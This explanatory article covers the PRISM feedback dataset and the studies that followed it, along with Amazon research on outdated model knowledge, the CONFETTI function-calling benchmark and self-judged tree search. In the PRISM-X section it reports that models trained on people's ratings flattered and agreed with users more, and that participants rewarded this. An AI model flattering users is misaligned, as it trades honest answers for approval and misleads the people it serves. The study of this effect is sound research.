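The ranking changed with the subject of the conversation and the group of participants. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. PaLM 2 dropped four places among US participants, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. The team also applied the same method to data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between anonymous models, and OpenAI's GPT models ranked higher there than in PRISM. Participants tended to give lower scores to refusals and higher scores to longer answers, but the style features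 the team measured explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

The regional shifts are weaker evidence than they look because rankings from small samples are unstable. When the team ranked models using 100 randomly chosen participants, the top ten often changed places. PRISM has only 60 people born in Asia outside the Middle East, so chance could explain much of a seven-place drop there.

The last analysis asked what happens when a small group picks one model for everyone. The team drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US and UK samples, found each group's highest-rated model, and looked at how the wider population rated it. They repeated this many times, and also drew groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 and over. To compare two ways of choosing a group, they checked whether one carried no greater risk of a poor result at any level:

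$$F_A(t) \le F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $F_A(t)$ is the chance that method $A$ leads to an average rating of $t$ or less.

Larger groups generally made better choices by this test, and in the US, all-male groups made worse choices for the population than groups drawn from everyone. Groups of only white Americans made choices that appeared slightly better for the population on average than those of mixed groups, but worse for people who were not white. No model suited most people, and even the most popular one in the US was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four opening answers.

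### Limits that the team acknowledged

About 99% of the text is in English. Kirk and colleagues accept that this limits the cultural variety the data can capture, and they call for feedback in other languages. They also acknowledge that Prolific workers are regular internet users who work for pay. Some may have given a provocative model a high score because it was more fun to talk to.

PRISM has very few participants from many countries. Almost half of the participants lived in the US or the UK, and 23 countries, including Brazil, were the birthplace of only one participant each. Nine people were born in India and four in China, and none of the participants lived in either country. Of the 118 people born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa. The team responds that PRISM is still more varied than earlier feedback datasets, and that other researchers can remove or reduce the US and UK samples.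 Those samples were not fully representative either. Adjusting them to fit the census better reduced them to 230 people in the US and 243 in the UK, and the US sample still had too many white participants.

Letting people choose their own subjects made the conversations more natural but harder to compare. The team also noted that developers had already trained the models to behave in certain ways, so participants could react only to the kinds of answers those models gave.

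### What later studies found

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) examined this last problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave the same everyday requests to 21 newer models. People varied widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values, and answers that emphasised security or self-expression. The models' answers in English nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

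They then tried to train models towards each of these values using PRISM's opening messages and answers. An AI judge, rather than PRISM's participants, chose the answer closest to each value. With the original answers, fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions only about half the time, no better than chance. When a single model instead wrote four deliberately different answers to each message, fine-tuned models won 70% to 90% of the time. The absolute figures are probably too high because the same judge picked the training answers and assessed the results, but this was true for both sets of answers. The comparison is therefore good evidence that PRISM's answers were too similar to teach these values, however varied its participants were.

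Zhang and colleagues released their own dataset, Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English. A typical participant held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and almost never rated the same answers. PRISM still has the advantage of recording scores, while Community Alignment records choices. *PEARL* (2026) compares PRISM with two other well-known datasets and describes it as the only public one with user IDs, user profiles, numerical ratings and several answers to each prompt.

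*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was the most direct test of PRISM's usefulness. The team included Vidgen and Hale but not Margatina. In 2025, they brought back 530 of the PRISM participants to compare four models from Meta's Llama family without knowing which was which. Two of the models had received further training on PRISM.

| Model | Use of PRISM | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) |
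|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Trained on everyone's ratings, with settings learned for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | None | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | Description of the person added to the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on PRISM clearly helped, but most of the gain came from the pooled ratings, and tailoring the model to each person added only about 1.5 points. Prompting worked poorly, but this may not hold for stronger models, since the team used fairly small ones and did not optimise the prompts. Part of the improvement came from longer answers, which participants tended to prefer. The trained models also flattered people and agreed with them more. Participants rewarded this, though Kirk and colleagues warn that it may not be good for people over time.

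In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM to predict which answers people would choose, and also found little benefit from personal information. Information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved it by 1.11. The values people stated in the survey revealed little about how they responded to concrete features such as length. Specific comments were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

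These results do not prove that people want much the same thing. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between individuals, especially over length, but could not measure them well from about six conversations per person. *Drift* (2025) likewise describes PRISM as having too few ratings per person to model an individual's preferences reliably. If the answers people rated were also too similar, as Zhang and colleagues found, the ratings would have missed some differences between people.

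Some ratings are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in which one person rated identical answers to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The search kept only pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so it does not show how common such differences are.

Researchers have also used PRISM's profiles to simulate participants. For *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), GPT-4o played all 1,500 people and produced about 110,000 preferences. PRISM-X gives reason for caution about such data. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the returning participants and hold its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real people did. But it picked a person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.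 The simulated users also avoided subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

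## Testing language models at Amazon Web Services

Margatina's papers at Amazon mostly concern questions with a checkable answer, such as who heads a government or which function a program should call, whereas PRISM recorded which answers people liked.

### Facts that go out of date

Margatina spent her 2022 internship in New York with Miguel Ballesteros and the team behind Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service. They studied temporal concept drift, the way language and facts change after a model is trained. In *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift*, Margatina, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked how to tell when a model's facts are out of date.

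They studied masked language models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. When the hidden word was the surname of the UK prime minister, the standard versions of RoBERTa, one such model, predicted the names of people who had served between 2010 and 2019. A version trained on tweets up to 2019 predicted "Boris", which counts as wrong because it is a first name. The expected answer was soon out of date too, since Boris Johnson left office in September 2022, the month the team was writing the paper.

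The team built its test, DynamicTempLAMA, from Wikidata, a public database that records when many of its facts were true. They chose 16 kinds of fact, such as which team an athlete plays for, and wrote a sentence with a blank for each. A program collects the facts that were true in each quarter from 2019 to mid-2022, then compares neighbouring quarters and sorts the facts into unchanged, updated, new and deleted. Unchanged facts test whether a model has kept old knowledge, and updated and new ones test whether it has learned recent changes. Anyone can rerun the program for later periods to keep the test up to date.

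The team tested 11 versions of RoBERTa that Loureiro and colleagues had released. Each had trained on tweets up to the end of a different quarter, from late 2019 to mid-2022. The team measured their knowledge in three ways:

- *Single-token probing* hides one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and checks the model's top predictions for it. Most answers are longer than that, so this method could use only about 450 of the 8,500 examples per quarter.
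- *Multi-token generation* tries blanks of one to five tokens, fills each from left to right, and compares the results with all the accepted answers.
- *MLM scoring* generates nothing. It hides the tokens of a correct answer one at a time and measures how probable the model finds each of them, so it works for answers of any length.

All 11 models did about equally well in single-token probing, but newer models did better in multi-token generation. In MLM scoring, where lower is better, the newest model scored about 21 on every quarter's facts and the oldest scored about 34 or 35.

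The scoring result is weak evidence that the older model's facts were outdated. The newest model led by 13.4 points on facts from the second quarter of 2019, which both models could have learned, and by 13.9 points on facts from the second quarter of 2022. Outdated knowledge should have widened the gap much more, so most of the newest model's lead may come from extra training.

Alternatively, the quarterly tests may have contained mostly the same facts, but the paper is inconsistent about this. According to one passage, about 95% of the examples are updated facts and under 2% are unchanged. According to another, the single-token results are level because the test consists almost entirely of unchanged facts.

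The results on updated facts alone are better evidence of ageing. Models tended to do best on the quarter in which their training ended and worse on the next, although the pattern varied. The models performed similarly on unchanged facts, so training on newer tweets had apparently not erased much. Margatina and colleagues caution that a wrong answer does not prove a model lacks a fact, because a differently worded question might have produced the right answer.

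### The later post

Margatina was back at Amazon by 2024, when the PRISM paper by Kirk and colleagues listed her at AWS AI Labs. Her latest documented affiliation is in CONFETTI, a paper from June 2025. Neither paper gives her job title or start date.

On her homepage, Margatina still describes herself as a final-year doctoral student, and the most recent news item is from October 2023. Her list of papers, *publications*, includes the two from 2025 but none from 2026. Her author page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of NLP papers, is titled *Katerina Margatina* and also lists none from 2026. These sources therefore do not document her role in 2026.

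### CONFETTI and function calling

Function calling lets a language model use outside software. A developer gives the model a list of functions, describing what each one does and what inputs it needs. The model outputs the name of a function and values for its inputs, for example `get_leave_balance(employee_id=4471)`. The developer's software then runs the function and returns the result to the model.

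Conversations make this hard to test, because a model can reach the same goal in several ways. For example, it might ask for a date before looking up flights, or afterwards. A test can simulate the user, but then the simulator's mistakes affect the score. It can also set the user's messages in advance, but this penalises models that take a different approach. In CONFETTI, Alkhouli and colleagues tested one turn at a time, giving the model the correct conversation up to a certain point and having it produce the next call.

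The benchmark has 109 conversations with 313 user turns and covers 86 APIs, or sets of functions, for tasks such as booking travel and managing meetings. Linguists wrote the conversations, each playing both the user and the assistant. Most conversations had to include a particular difficulty. In 11 the user leaves out necessary information, in 15 the user asks for something the functions can't do, and in others the user changes their mind.

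The program scores a call by comparing its function name, input names and input values with those in the correct call. Most of these either match or do not, but a model called AlignScore gives text values partial credit based on how closely their meanings agree. For example, "Laptop screen broken" can earn credit when the correct value is "broken laptop screen". The paper calls the result the AST soft score, after the abstract syntax tree, a way of splitting a call into its parts.

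The table shows the five models with the highest scores and the one with the lowest, out of 11. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Soft score | Chains of two calls | Right kind of reply | Valid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 40.91 | 17.29 | 69.68 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.46 | 21.46 | 73.15 | 72.4 |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 33.97 | under 15 | 66.21 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.19 | 16.39 | – | 62.7 |
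| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.29 | under 15 | 50.98 | 59.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.30 | under 15 | 63.80 | 36.3 |

The paper's abstract gives Nova Pro's score as 40.01%, probably a misprint. "Right kind of reply" means the model correctly chose between calling a function, asking the user something, giving information and refusing. A common mistake was calling a function when the model should have replied to the user. "Valid inputs" is the share of inputs that another model, GPT-4o mini, judged to have a basis in the conversation. GPT-4o mini accepted only 83.1% of the inputs in the reference calls, so its judgements are rough.

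Some requests need a chain of calls. Suppose a manager asks how much leave Maria has left. The model must first look up her employee number and then use it to look up her leave. CONFETTI multiplies the scores of the individual calls:

$$s_{\text{chain}} = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_J$$

The chain's score is the product of the scores for its calls. If the first call scores 0.9 and the second 0.5, the chain scores 0.45. If the first call uses the wrong function, it scores 0 and so does the chain. The program supplies Maria's correct number when it tests the second call, even if the model got the first call wrong, so an error in the first call does not lower the second call's score.

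This rule accounts for part of the drop on chains. A model that scored 0.6 on every call would get 0.36 on chains of two and 0.22 on chains of three, even if later calls were no harder. On chains of three or more, almost all the models usually failed. Nova Pro scored 17.71%, slightly higher than on chains of two, but there were only 47 of these longer chains.

An Amazon model came first on the test, which Amazon had written. Alkhouli and colleagues used human-written conversations partly to avoid favouring any family of models, since other tests had used model-written ones, but an internal Amazon model still produced the simulated function results in the conversations. They also tried two ways of prompting each model and reported the better result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on chains of two function calls, choosing the right kind of reply and giving valid inputs, so any advantage for Amazon's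 models did not extend to every measure.

Supplying the correct history may also make scores too high. Llama 3.1 405B did better in longer conversations, perhaps because the earlier correct calls served as worked examples. In real use, the history would include any mistakes the model had made.

### When a model judges its own attempts

Margatina was the fourth of nine authors on a study of whether a model could improve by making several attempts and judging them itself. The first author was Karthikeyan K, an AWS intern from Duke University. The team presented the study at a workshop on language model agents in Vienna in July 2025.

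The method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of attempted solutions. The model writes an answer, criticises it, writes a revised version and gives each version a reward. To decide which attempt to develop next, the search balances promising attempts against neglected ones. The usual formula is:

$$\mathrm{UCT} = Q + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $Q$ is the attempt's estimated value based on its rewards, $n$ is how often the search has visited it, $N$ is how often the search has visited the attempt before it in the tree, and $w$ is the weight on exploration. With $w = 0.5$ and $N = 9$, an attempt with a value of 0.6 and eight visits scores about 0.86. One with a value of 0.5 and a single visit scores about 1.24, so the search selects the second attempt.

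In the original version of the method, the search could check attempts against the true answer and return the first match. That works in a benchmark, but a user with a new problem has no answer key. K and colleagues therefore also ran the search without the key for up to ten rounds and tried different ways of picking the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

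| Method | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 81.3 | 42.6 | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Search with the true answer | 95.8 | 82.0 | 96.4 | 92.3 |
| Search, random attempt | 75.1 | 45.0 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Search, most common answer | 88.3 | 60.8 | 90.5 | 78.6 |
| Search, attempt with highest average reward | 77.6 | 46.9 | 85.4 | 68.5 |

The models often generated the right answer, but their ratings did not reliably identify it. Picking the attempt a model had rated highest was little better than picking one at random, and for three of the four models it was worse than not searching. Picking the most common answer improved every model's accuracy. Weighting the count of each answer by the model's average rewards cut Llama 3's accuracy from 88.3% to 42.2% but made almost no difference for the two Claude models.

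The team then tried ToolTalk, a function-calling test by Farn and Shin. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's calls that were correct, and recall, the share of the required calls it made. The search did not run functions, because some real actions cannot be undone. For the results in the table, the model chose the attempt with the highest reward. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

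| Method | Sonnet precision | Sonnet recall | Sonnet F1 | Haiku F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 65.6 | 76.5 | 70.6 | 63.8 |
| Search with general criticism | 50.2 | 63.0 | 55.9 | 60.5 |
| With instructions to penalise invented inputs | 53.2 | 60.6 | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| With worked examples of good and bad calls | 70.8 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 61.5 |
| With a separate check of every input | 75.4 | 54.4 | 63.2 | 66.3 |

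Both models performed worse with search, mainly because they invented inputs and then did not detect the error. When a user asked for a new account without giving any details, one model registered it with a made-up email address and the password "password123".

Checking every input separately reduced this problem but created another. The check tested whether the user had supplied each value, although some values have to come from an earlier function call. When one user wanted to change the location of a birthday party, the model asked for the event's ID number, which it could have found in the calendar. The check raised Haiku's F1 slightly above its score without search, but only by about as much as scores varied between runs. None of the added feedback brought Sonnet's F1 back to its original level.

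The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the poor results. Even when an answer was right, the prompt described it as "a weak or incorrect answer" and included an instruction to point out every flaw. The type of search was probably not the main cause, since a simpler depth-first search also left both models below their original scores.

### Function-calling tests in 2026

Newer models have replaced all those tested in CONFETTI and the self-feedback study, so the scores do not describe current systems. Comparing a model's calls with reference calls is now often only one part of a larger assessment. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), for example, also assesses whether error messages are clear enough for the model to correct itself.

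*CirrusBench* (2026), a test based on cloud customer service, separates errors that a single score can hide. It checks whether the model was right to use a tool, whether it picked the right one, whether the call worked and whether the reply contains what the customer needs. *AgentEval* (2026) runs real tools over several turns and stores the state of the system before and after, so evaluators can check what an agent changed. CONFETTI, by contrast, runs no functions and takes every result from the prepared conversation.

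Researchers now also test the software around the model. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) kept the tasks the same and found that results could change with the model, the software framework and the protocol connecting the parts. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* argues that as models improve, this surrounding software increasingly limits performance. If so, a model's score on isolated calls predicts less reliably how a complete agent will perform.
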